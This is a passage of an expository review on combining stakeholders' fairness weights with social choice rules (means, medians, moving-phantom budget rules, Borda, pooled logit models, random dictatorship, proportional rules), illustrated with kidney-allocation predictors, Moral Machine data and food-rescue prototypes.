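| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | A, B, C |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | B, C, A |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | C, A, B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which each person has a consistent ranking but the majority does not. If a committee votes on two of the policies and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the outcome.

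The mean weights are one third each, so every policy scores 1 and all three tie. A logit model fitted to everyone's answers about the three pairs also finds equal weights. *Maximal lotteries*, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reviews, deal with cycles by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery has majority support against them on average. Here each policy gets a one-in-three chance. A hospital could rotate its policies monthly, but patients might not understand why the rules kept changing.

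Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids such trouble altogether. Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out, Arrow imposed these conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is a complete ranking without cycles.
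- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group (unanimity).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Only a dictatorship satisfies all of them, meaning a rule that always copies one particular person's ranking.

Arrow's theorem applies in full to these three policies even when everyone ranks them using additive weights, because each of the six possible rankings fits some weight vector. For example, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give the ranking A, C, B.

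Averaging avoids the theorem by using the weights, which contain more information than the rankings. As a result, the outcome can change even when everyone's ranking stays the same, which Arrow's last condition was meant to exclude. If the first person changes their weights to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), they still rank the policies A, B, C, but the mean becomes (0.30, 0.33, 0.37), and policy C, the one this person likes least, now wins outright. This makes sense if the new weights mean that the person minds C less than before, but the change could also be noise in the estimate, in which case the noise has decided the outcome.

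### The median works for two criteria but not for three

With two criteria, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Each pair of options has at most one tie point, and everyone whose weight is above it prefers the same option. If the number of people is odd, the person with the median weight is always on the majority side, so majority voting reproduces that person's ranking. This is a version of the median voter theorem, which goes back to Duncan Black's work in the 1940s. The median weight among the three kidney judges is 0.7, so the vote selects Version 2.

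The cycle above shows that such a person may not exist when there are three criteria. A natural substitute is the median of the reported weights, taken separately for each criterion. For the three people in the table, each median is 0.1, so the medians sum to 0.3 instead of 1. If each person instead splits their weight equally between a different pair of criteria, each median is 0.5 and they sum to 1.5. Dividing by the total would give equal weights in both cases. But if each person puts all their weight on a different criterion, every median is zero, so the medians can't be rescaled to sum to 1.

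The problem extends beyond the median. Suppose a rule sets each criterion's weight using only the weights people reported for that criterion, gives zero to any criterion that everyone gives zero, and always produces weights that sum to one. In the early 1980s, Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, and then János Aczél, Che Tat Ng and Wagner, showed that with three or more criteria such a rule must be a weighted mean.

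The core of the proof is short. Let $x$, $y$ and $1-x-y$ be the lists of weights that people report for three criteria, and let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be the functions that turn these lists into social weights. When everybody gives one criterion zero, the other two social weights must sum to one, so $f_1(x) + f_2(1-x) = 1$ and $f_1(x) + f_3(1-x) = 1$. Hence $f_2 = f_3$, and by the same argument all criteria share one function $f$. Now compare the reports $(x, y, 1-x-y)$ with $(x+y, 0, 1-x-y)$. The third criterion gets the same social weight both times, which leaves

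$$f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y).$$

Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, the only solutions are $f(x) = \sum_i a_i x_i$, where the $a_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. If the rule treats everyone equally, each $a_i$ is $1/n$ and the result is the ordinary mean.

With only two criteria, the median remains available because there is no third criterion to compare with. A rule that drops the condition on zeros can add a fixed amount for each criterion, for instance by averaging the mean with equal weights. A rule can also let a criterion's weight depend on the reports about other criteria, as the geometric mean does when it is rescaled to sum to one. This is not obviously a defect, since there is no strong reason for the balance between the remaining criteria to stay exactly the same when a respondent lowers their weight on calibration.

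### Harsanyi's theorem and the problem of scale

A different argument for the mean comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 considered choices under uncertainty. Suppose that every person, and the group as a whole, ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever everybody is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant. If each person's utility is the additive score $w_i\cdot\phi$, where a higher score is better, then

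$$\sum_i a_i\,(w_i\cdot\phi) = \Bigl(\sum_i a_i w_i\Bigr)\cdot\phi,$$

so the social weighting is again a weighted mean of the weight vectors.

The theorem does not fix the factors $a_i$. Multiplying someone's utility by ten leaves all their choices the same but gives them ten times the influence on the sum. To treat people equally, the analyst needs a common scale, and choices alone do not provide one. Making the entries of every weight vector sum to one is one possible convention. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* instead scales every vector to length one, so the squares of its entries sum to one. Suppose one person's weights are (1, 0) and another's are (0.5, 0.5). The mean under the first convention puts 0.75 on the first criterion. Under the second, the mean puts 0.71 on it after being rescaled to sum to one. If two options tie when this weight is 0.73, the two conventions favor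 different options.

Harsanyi's argument also needs utilities that describe how people choose under uncertainty. An analyst who asks only about known options learns how a person ranks them, and the ranking is the same whether the person's utility is the weighted sum or its square. To tell these apart, the analyst would have to ask about gambles, such as a 50% chance of each of two versions of the predictor.

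The problem of scale is easy to overlook in practice. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes evaluating AI systems on several measures, using a weighted mean of stakeholder groups' weights in which each group has an importance factor. Waggoner argues that no group can dominate unless its factor gives it more authority, but this is true only if the groups' weights have similar totals. One of the paper's formulas turns a utility $u$ into a weight of $e^u$. A group with utilities of 5 and 4 for two measures then contributes weights of 148 and 55, while a group with utilities of 0 and 1 contributes 1 and 2.7. The first group decides the result even if both have the same importance factor. Rescaling each group's weights to sum to one before averaging would fix this, subject to the doubts above about whether that is the right scale.

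### Rules that reward honest reports

Taking the mean also gives people a reason to exaggerate their weights. In the cycle example, the first person can report (1, 0, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The mean then moves from equal weights to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and policy A wins.

Combining people's proposals for dividing a budget between projects is the same mathematical problem, since each person proposes shares that sum to one. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) looked for strategy-proof rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting. They assumed that each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own proposal, measured by the sum of absolute differences across projects.

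For two projects, or two criteria, the median is strategy-proof. A person whose weight is above the median can move it only by reporting a number below it, which pushes the result further from what they want. Hervé Moulin had already shown that, in this case, every continuous strategy-proof rule that treats people alike takes the median of the $n$ reports and $n+1$ fixed numbers, called phantoms. Freeman and colleagues show that spacing the phantoms evenly from 0 to 1 gives the only such rule that is also proportional. If 60% of people want all the weight on the first criterion and 40% want it all on the second, a proportional rule sets the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. For the three kidney judges, the phantoms are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The median of these and the reports 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 is 2/3, which happens to be the weight at which the two versions of the predictor tie.

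With three or more criteria, the medians again fail to sum to one. Freeman and colleagues solve this by letting the phantoms move. All of them start at zero, where they outnumber the reports, so every median is zero. They then rise until the medians sum to one. The stopping point depends on what people report, but Freeman and colleagues prove that this gives no one an incentive to lie. Rules differ in how the phantoms rise. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) describes the phantoms of the *independent markets* rule as rising together and staying equally spaced until they reach the upper limit, and those of the *utilitarian* rule as rising one after another.

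The utilitarian rule minimises the total distance between the result and people's proposals, and it heavily favours majorities. If 100 people want the whole budget to go to one project and 99 want it to go to another, the first project gets all of it. The independent markets rule is proportional, so it would split this budget almost equally.

However, the independent markets rule can produce a result that everybody would like to change. Suppose two people report (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). The phantoms stop at 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the medians are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The first criterion gets a weight of only 0.6, although both people wanted 0.8. Weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which are also the mean, would be closer to both proposals. Freeman and colleagues prove that the utilitarian rule is the only moving-phantom rule that never leaves room for an improvement that hurts nobody. That rule is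 not proportional, so every proportional moving-phantom rule can have this problem.

In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found strategy-proof rules for three or more alternatives that do not use moving phantoms. But they also showed that the known limits on how closely moving-phantom rules can approach a fair division apply to every continuous strategy-proof rule that treats all people alike and all alternatives alike.

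Fairness weights are only a means of choosing between options, so a further problem is that the combined weights can favour an option that everyone ranks lower. In the last example, suppose option X beats option Y by 0.06 on the first criterion and loses by 0.20 on each of the others. Both people prefer X, because its weighted gain is 0.048 and its weighted loss is 0.040, but the combined weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) select Y. The utilitarian rule can also overrule a unanimous preference. If two people report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), many divisions have the same total distance, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of the most even one, (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). No mixture of the two people's weights gives that result, so for some pairs of options the rule reverses a ranking that both people share. The mean never does this, because X's lead over Y under the mean weights is the average of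 its leads under each person's weights, which is positive if everyone prefers X.

The guarantee of honesty also assumes that people care about the weights themselves, but a patient probably cares more about which predictor the hospital uses. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if every ranking of three or more options is possible and every option can win, any rule for choosing one can be manipulated unless it is a dictatorship. Both conditions hold for policies A, B and C under the budget rules, so someone who cares only about the policy can sometimes gain by misreporting.

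### Averaging 1.3 million voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) averaged individual models on a large scale. They used 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 people on Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. For each person, they estimated weights on 23 features, such as the number of people involved and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They then averaged all the weight vectors to get a single model that chooses among whatever outcomes a car might face.

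Noothigattu and colleagues describe the last step as a vote. They prove that, once the car has the average model, almost any common voting rule selects the outcome with the highest average score. However, the theorem concerns rankings simulated from a single model, in which all remaining disagreement is random noise. The choice of voting rule does not matter because averaging has already removed the real disagreement between people. In the cycle example, the voting rules would all produce a three-way tie, although the three people have strong and opposite views.

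To check how much the averaging lost, the researchers compared its choices with a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. They used the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. The two methods chose the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten, so averaging closely approximated the Borda count in this population. The test can't show that the Borda count is the right rule, or that the individual models were accurate. Each person gave about 14 answers, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In simulations with only ten features, 30 answers per person were enough to pick the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers 92.4% of the time.

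The method also gives more influence to decisive people, because the vectors that Noothigattu and colleagues average are not scaled to sum to one and so still include each person's decisiveness $\tau$. Suppose one judge has a weight of 0.9 on the first of two criteria and $\tau = 10$, and another has a weight of 0.1 and $\tau = 1$. Their coefficients are (9, 1) and (0.1, 0.9), which average to a weight of 0.83 on the first criterion, whereas the plain mean of the weights is 0.5. The extra influence might be justified if decisive people feel more strongly, but it is harder to justify if they were just paying more attention. When someone has given fewer answers than there are weights, a model can usually fit those answers perfectly. The likelihood then keeps increasing as the coefficients grow, so that person's influence depends on where the program stops.

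### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Most systems that learn from human feedback fit one model to everybody's comparisons rather than a separate model for each person. Chatbot developers do this when they train a model on people's choices between responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people differ in ways the data do not record, such a model ranks options by their Borda count, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative.

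The result assumes that each option has its own free score $r$ and that all pairs are equally common in the data. The best-fitting logit scores then satisfy

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so the option with the higher Borda count always has the higher score. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Ernst Zermelo had this equation decades before anyone applied it to people who disagree.

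The winner under the Borda count can depend on which other options are on the list. Among the three kidney judges, Version 2 beats Version 1 by two votes to one. Suppose an engineer adds two slightly worse copies of Version 1, with gaps in predictive equality of 0.16 and 0.17 instead of 0.15. The two judges at 0.7 rank Version 2 first, followed by Version 1 and its copies, while the judge at 0.1 ranks Version 2 last. Version 1 now wins with $2+2+3 = 7$ points to Version 2's $3+3+0 = 6$, even though no judge would choose either copy. Engineers who tune a predictor produce many near-copies, so this could easily happen by accident. The survey describes a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to options with many similar alternatives, but someone has to decide which options count as similar.

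Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people report their utilities as numbers rather than compare options, a model fitted by least squares learns the average utility. This is why only the average ratings mattered in the 2025 kidney study. If the same respondents had compared pairs of tools, fitting one model to everyone would have applied a different aggregation rule.

Pooled comparisons can also hide how strongly people feel. In one population, everyone is indifferent between two options, so each wins 50% of the time. In another, a third of people prefer the first option by 4 units of utility and the rest prefer the second by 1.05. With logit errors and $\tau = 1$, each option again wins 50% of the time, but the first has an average utility advantage of 0.63. No amount of pooled data on this pair can distinguish the two populations. The method in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*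 for estimating the average weight vector avoids this problem only because it assumes additive utilities with weight vectors of equal length and lets the analyst ask about every possible trade-off.

Keeping track of who gave each answer helps only if the analyst uses a suitable rule. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example in which half the population values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons are tied for every pair, so a single model cannot identify B as the compromise. With a separate model for each half, the analyst can choose B by maximising either the product of the utilities or the utility of the worse-off half. But averaging the two models would still produce a tie, since each option averages 0.5. To favour the compromise, the rule must give extra weight to whoever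 is less satisfied, as the social welfare functions with $\alpha > 0$ do.

### When a fitted model contradicts everybody

The Borda count satisfies unanimity, but this guarantee can fail when each option's score must be a weighted sum of criteria, as it must in any method for learning fairness weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for the logit model and for almost any other method that minimises a convex penalty for disagreeing with people's answers. Their counterexample has six options, every person has additive preferences, and the analyst sees everybody's complete ranking. Everybody prefers one option to another, but the fitted model ranks the two in the opposite order.

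This can happen with the three kidney judges. The pooled fit to the five pairs described at the start puts a weight of 1 on predictive equality. Suppose a sixth pair is added, in which option A has a gap of 0.001 in predictive equality and option B has a gap of 0.004 in predictive parity. The options tie at a weight of 0.8, so all three judges prefer A. But the gaps are so small that getting this pair wrong adds very little to the penalty, so the best fit stays at 1 and the model ranks B above A.

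Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) give a similar explanation in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Fitting a model to people who disagree limits how large its coefficients can become, and comparisons that are common or involve large differences have the most influence on how that limited size is divided among the coefficients. They also treat each criterion as a voter, so violating unanimity means preferring an option that is worse on every criterion. Non-negative weights rule out that failure, but not the one in the kidney example, where the voters are people.

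More flexible models do not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. What does help is changing the questions. If the differences between options are equally common in every direction and have the same length, the additive model satisfies unanimity, under some further assumptions. For the logit model there is a short argument. Let $q$ be the vector of differences in a question, $y = \pm 1$ the answer, and $\beta$ the coefficients. The penalty for one answer is

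$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-y\,\beta\cdot q}\bigr) = \log\bigl(2\cosh(\tfrac12\beta\cdot q)\bigr) - \tfrac12\,y\,\beta\cdot q.$$

When the questions cover all directions evenly, the average of the first term depends only on the length of $\beta$. For each person, the average of $yq$ points along that person's own weight vector and has the same length for everyone. The pooled fit therefore points in the direction of the mean of the weight vectors, each scaled to length one. This kind of averaging always satisfies unanimity but, as Hollender and Kraiczy confirm, can still contradict a majority. An analyst can only approximate this even coverage for fairness criteria, because no predictor can produce certain combinations of gaps.

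Ge and colleagues instead change the rule. Every additive rule based only on which option the majority prefers in each pair violates unanimity in some cases. Their rule also uses each option's Copeland score, the number of other options it beats by majority vote. It gives first place to the highest-scoring option that some weight vector can put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, then fills second place in the same way, and so on down the list. The result satisfies unanimity, and it matches the majority's ranking whenever a weight vector can reproduce that ranking. However, the method assumes that each person's ranking fits some weight vector, and the interviews with people who used thresholds suggest that many rankings would not.

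Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They also point out an easily corrected mistake in the 2024 proof. Their method adds a separate correction to each option's weighted sum and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. The size of the corrections indicates how badly a weighted sum fits the group's views. Corrections for existing options can't be applied to a new one, so a second version of the method also aims to make the weighted sum accurate without them. On a dataset of real people's preferences, the weighted sum violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a standard logit fit. For a hospital, a large correction would suggest that people value something about a predictor that is missing from the list of criteria.

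The table compares the main rules. "Unanimity" and "majority" refer to preferences between options, and the majority column applies only when there is no cycle. All rows except the first are for cases with at least three criteria and three options.

| Rule | What it combines | Always gives a result (or a tie) | Satisfies unanimity | Follows the majority | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
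| Median weight, two criteria | weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean of weight vectors | weights | yes | yes | no | no |
| Utilitarian budget rule | weights | yes | no | no | only if people care about the weights themselves |
| Independent markets | weights | yes | no | no | only if people care about the weights themselves |
| Majority vote on each pair | rankings | no | yes | yes | no |
| Borda count | rankings | yes | yes | no | no |
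| One additive logit model | raw answers | yes | no | no | no |
| Ge and colleagues' Copeland rule | rankings | yes | yes | yes, if some weight vector fits | no |

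## How averaging treats minorities and strategic respondents

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) that, although averaging gives everyone's weights the same influence, a group that makes up 30% of respondents can get its way in much less than 30% of disputes. They analysed the averaging step that Noothigattu and colleagues applied to the Moral Machine data, first with honest respondents and then with respondents who misreport their preferences to get a better result.

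### Honest answers

The model divides the population into a majority and a minority, and the minority's share $\alpha$ is below one half. Everyone in a group has the same unit preference vector, $\theta_A$ for the majority and $\theta_D$ for the minority. The average, $\theta_C$, points in the direction of $(1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_D$ and determines the outcome whenever the two groups disagree.

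Let $q$ be the difference between two options. A group's choice depends only on which side of a line $q$ falls, where the line is perpendicular to the group's vector. If the two vectors are an angle $\varphi$ apart, so are the two lines, and the groups disagree when $q$ falls into one of the two wedges between them. Each wedge has an angle of $\varphi$. If $q$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the groups therefore disagree with probability $2\varphi/2\pi$, and they agree with probability

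$$\frac{\pi-\varphi}{\pi}.$$

Since the average lies between the two vectors, it agrees with the minority whenever it disagrees with the majority. The share of disputes that the minority wins is therefore the angle between $\theta_C$ and $\theta_A$ divided by the angle between $\theta_D$ and $\theta_A$. If a 30% minority's vector is at right angles to the majority's, the average is $\arctan(0.3/0.7) = 23°$ from the majority's vector, and the minority wins $23/90$, or 26%, of disputes. The table gives the results for other angles.

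| Angle between the groups | Groups disagree | 30% minority prevails in disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% of the time | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

A minority loses most from averaging when it disagrees with the majority most often. When the two groups' vectors are nearly opposed, most of the minority's vector cancels against the majority's, and only the small part perpendicular to the majority's can change the average's direction.

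However, counting disputes ignores how much each one matters. The minority wins a dispute when $\alpha\,|\theta_D\cdot q|$ is larger than $(1-\alpha)\,|\theta_A\cdot q|$. A 30% minority therefore wins when it has more than 2.3 times as much at stake per person as the majority. If vectors of equal length represent equal concern, averaging gives the minority the disputes it cares about most, so the shortfall is less serious than the percentages suggest.

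### What changes with fairness weights

Preferences in moral dilemmas can point in opposite directions, since one person may want to spare pedestrians and another passengers. But fairness weights are never negative, so two weight vectors are at most 90° apart. If the vectors have length one, averaging them lets a 30% minority win between 26% and 30% of disputes, which is at worst slightly less than its share.

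That range no longer holds if the weights are scaled to sum to one, because a vector that spreads its weight over several criteria is then shorter and pulls the average less. Suppose the majority cares only about the first of two criteria and a 30% minority weights both equally. The share of disputes the minority wins falls to 22%. If the two groups swap views, it rises to 37%. If there are ten criteria, and the majority cares about only one while the 30% minority weights all ten equally, the minority wins 10%. The choice of scale can therefore matter more to a minority than the angle does.

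The other important assumption is that differences between options are equally common in every direction. With two criteria, the three kidney judges, whose weights are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, disagree about pairs of predictors with tie points between 0.1 and 0.7. Since their mean weight is 0.5, the judge at 0.1 wins when the tie point is above 0.5. If tie points are evenly spread along the scale, this judge wins exactly a third of disputes, and there is no shortfall. But if engineers only build predictors whose tie points lie between 0.1 and 0.5, this judge loses every dispute. Because Chouldechova's identity and the available data restrict which gaps are possible, a hospital would have to check its actual list of predictors to see whether the assumption holds.

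Feffer and colleagues treat each group as uniform to keep the analysis simple, and they say that the problems remain when views vary within groups. The exact percentages would change, though, and their calculations don't show by how much.

### Misreporting to move the average

In the second part of the analysis, each group can report any vector of length one. The minority can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most $\arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, which is 25° for a 30% minority. Because the majority has the larger share, it can always cancel the minority's sideways pull by reporting a vector that leans the other way, so that the average points exactly where the majority wants.

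A pure equilibrium is a pair of reports, chosen without randomising, that neither group would change on its own. In any such equilibrium the majority must get its true vector, since otherwise it would change its report. It therefore wins every dispute, including the 26% that a minority whose vector is at right angles to the majority's would have won if both groups had reported honestly.

Feffer and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the true vectors is below $180° - \arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the minority's share. The limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and 125° for a 45% minority. At larger angles, the minority can always gain by changing its report to pull the average around from the other side, so the reports never settle.

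These results do not carry over directly to fairness weights either. When the groups are at right angles, the majority's equilibrium report is about (0.90, −0.43), which puts a negative weight on the criterion the minority cares about. A rule that accepts only non-negative weights prevents this and gives the minority some protection.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, work out how much averaging protects a minority in a vote on a single number between 0 and 1, such as the weight on the first of two criteria. Suppose a 70% majority wants a weight of 0.6 and the minority wants 0.1. The minority reports 0 to pull the average down. The majority can bring the average up to 0.6 by reporting $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.857$. But a majority that wants 0.9 gets only 0.7, even if all its members report 1.

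| Majority wants | Minority wants | Average if all are honest | Average if all are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the minority is better off when everyone is strategic because it has more room to exaggerate than the majority. In general, a 30% minority can secure a weight of up to 0.3 for the criterion it prefers. The majority gets what it wants only if it was already willing to give that criterion a weight of at least 0.3.

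Members of a group don't need to coordinate for this to happen. Renault and Trannoy prove that when individuals act on their own, an equilibrium always exists and its outcome is unique. If respondents have equal influence, that outcome is the median of the weights they truly want and the evenly spaced numbers $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. The proportional strategy-proof rule with evenly spaced phantoms gives the same outcome. A hospital that expects strategic answers could therefore use the phantom rule from the start, and the judges would have no reason to exaggerate.

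### When to expect exaggeration

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested whether people do this in a laboratory experiment. 120 participants in groups of five divided a budget among three projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and earned more money the closer the result came to it. Half the groups used the mean, and the others used the median for each project, rescaled to add up to the full budget.

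Under the mean, 5.7% of votes were honest. When participants didn't know the others' ideals, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. About 36% of votes matched the predicted equilibrium strategy exactly, which usually meant giving the whole budget to one project. Fewer participants found that strategy when it required them to support a project other than their favourite. Under the rescaled median, 19% of votes were honest and participants earned more on average. With three projects, participants could also gain by misreporting under that rule, but the profitable misreport was hard to work out and nobody found it.

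The participants knew the rule, had money at stake and saw the result of each round. Respondents to an anonymous paid survey usually have none of these reasons to exaggerate. Members of the Prolific panel in the kidney studies earned the same whatever they answered, and nobody in a panel of 75 can move the average much. Reporting a weight of 1 instead of 0.6 shifts it by about 0.005.

If 25 of the 75 belonged to an organised group and all did the same, they would shift the average by 0.13, enough to change which predictor a hospital selects. A patient association or a group of transplant centres would have a stake in the outcome, and could study the rule and tell its members how to answer. The analyst could not easily detect this, because an exaggerated answer looks like a sincere one from someone with strong views. Strategic behaviour is therefore a minor concern in a one-off survey of the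 public, but a serious one when a regulator invites interested parties to submit weights.

### Drawing one respondent at random

As an alternative to averaging, Feffer and colleagues discuss random dictatorship, which uses the weights of one randomly chosen respondent. Respondents gain nothing by misreporting their weights, because a report has an effect only if it is chosen, and then it is used unchanged. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average, however much the groups disagree.

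However, if a hospital draws once and keeps the result for years, the minority has a 70% chance of getting nothing. Feffer and colleagues also mention older objections that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

A hospital could instead draw a new respondent for each decision. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single model that answers at random, with suitable probabilities, can give every person the same expected welfare as these repeated draws, or come as close as the developer likes. Randomizing each decision spreads the luck over many decisions, but two identical cases can still get different answers.

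The more serious drawback of a random dictatorship is that it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose a change benefits each member of a 30% minority by 10 and harms everyone else by 1. The average gain is $0.3\times 10 - 0.7\times 1 = 2.3$ per person, yet a random dictator rejects the change 70% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a random dictatorship can lose nearly all the welfare that the best model achieves. In their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited. People's views on kidneys and food differed more in strength than in direction.

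Other strategy-proof rules cannot avoid such losses entirely. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that when $k$ people supply comparisons, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable result.

### Medians and maximin

Feffer and colleagues also consider taking the median of each entry in the preference vectors. In their model this removes the incentive to lie, but the median is always the majority's own vector. The minority therefore has no influence on the result even when everyone is honest, so it does worse than under averaging. Adding phantoms helps the minority when there are two criteria. A 30% minority that puts all its weight on one criterion then secures a weight of 0.3 for that criterion.

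A maximin rule favours the minority most, because it makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. With two criteria, one version picks the midpoint between the lowest and highest preferred weights. If the majority wants 0.6 and the minority wants 0.1, the result is 0.35, whatever the groups' sizes. A single person with an extreme view therefore has as much influence as everybody else combined. That person can also gain by exaggerating. In this example, reporting 0 instead of 0.1 lowers the result to 0.30.

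Wojtowicz and colleagues study a more flexible version, which maximises average welfare provided that nobody falls below a chosen floor. The floor might be what each person would get if the model answered at random. Raising it to the highest level that everyone can reach gives maximin. The solution also maximises a weighted average that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In a dataset of 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot responses, stricter floors protected the worst-off but lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. The formula doesn't distinguish a fair complaint from unusual tastes, so someone has to decide which of these those few people have.

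### Giving each group its share

Proportional rules are designed to give a minority its share without leaving the result to chance. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) consider a series of decisions and require, for example, that a group with 30% of the voters gets at least 30% of the decisions if its members always agree. To see how this could work, suppose every voter gets an equal budget of virtual money to spend only on decisions they support. With 100 voters and ten decisions priced at one unit each, everyone starts with 0.1 units, so a minority of 30 can pay for three decisions.

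One study compared proportional rules with majority voting and with a single pooled model on the Moral Machine data. Each of 197 countries had its own model, which voted on dilemmas chosen because the countries disagreed about them. The pooled model had equal amounts of data from every country but still made the same choice as the plurality of countries in 84% of cases. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly.

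Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when a pooled logit model chooses options at random with its fitted probabilities, everyone's expected welfare is the same as if a randomly drawn respondent had answered each question. This result requires training questions as varied as those the model faces in use. The minority loses this guarantee when the developer always takes the option with the highest score, as Chandak and colleagues did.

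Proportional rules usually reduce average satisfaction, since choosing the most popular option every time maximises it. On ballots from elections in California and Colorado, however, one of the rules made satisfaction more equal while barely lowering the average. Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule in their setting can be strategy-proof. Random dictatorship is an exception only because it is proportional on average rather than in every series of decisions.

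These rules also need several decisions to divide among stakeholders, whereas a hospital may be choosing a single predictor. It could treat age, gender and race as separate decisions, or revisit the choice every year. If it needs a ranking of predictors, it can use the squared Kemeny rule, one of two rules that John Kemeny proposed in 1959. Later researchers almost entirely ignored it, but *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) argues that it suits cases where every ranking should have influence in proportion to its weight. Kemeny's better-known rule picks the ranking that disagrees with people's rankings on the fewest pairs in total. When 70% of people share one ranking and the other 30% share another, it returns the majority's. The squared rule squares each person's number of disagreements before adding them up, so large disagreements count for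 more. If the two groups' rankings differ on ten pairs, the squared rule's ranking agrees with the minority on exactly three of them.

Unlike averaging weights, this rule counts the disputed pairs themselves, so the minority's share doesn't depend on how the tie points are spread. But the rule doesn't determine which three pairs the minority wins, because every ranking between the two that splits the pairs seven to three is tied. If all three pairs are near the bottom of the list and the hospital uses only the top predictor, the minority gains nothing.

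## Prototype systems built from stakeholders' judgements

A few projects have used people's judgements to build a rule for allocating food, money or organs, so researchers can check the resulting rule as well as the method. These projects weigh criteria such as need, distance and years of life, rather than the gaps in error rates that the patient and the surgeon complained about, but the problems of inference and aggregation are much the same.

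### Individual models that rank every recipient

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity whose food donation data Pardeshi and colleagues later used. Shops and caterers report surplus food, a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had over 100 donations to place and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save work and send more food to where the need was greatest. Sending food to those areas can mean longer drives, because many donors are in wealthier ones.

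The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six from donors and six volunteer drivers (counting a couple who took part together as one). All but the staff had answered an email from the charity, and only 15 of the 23 completed every session. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues reasoned that these people knew little about how deliveries work, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

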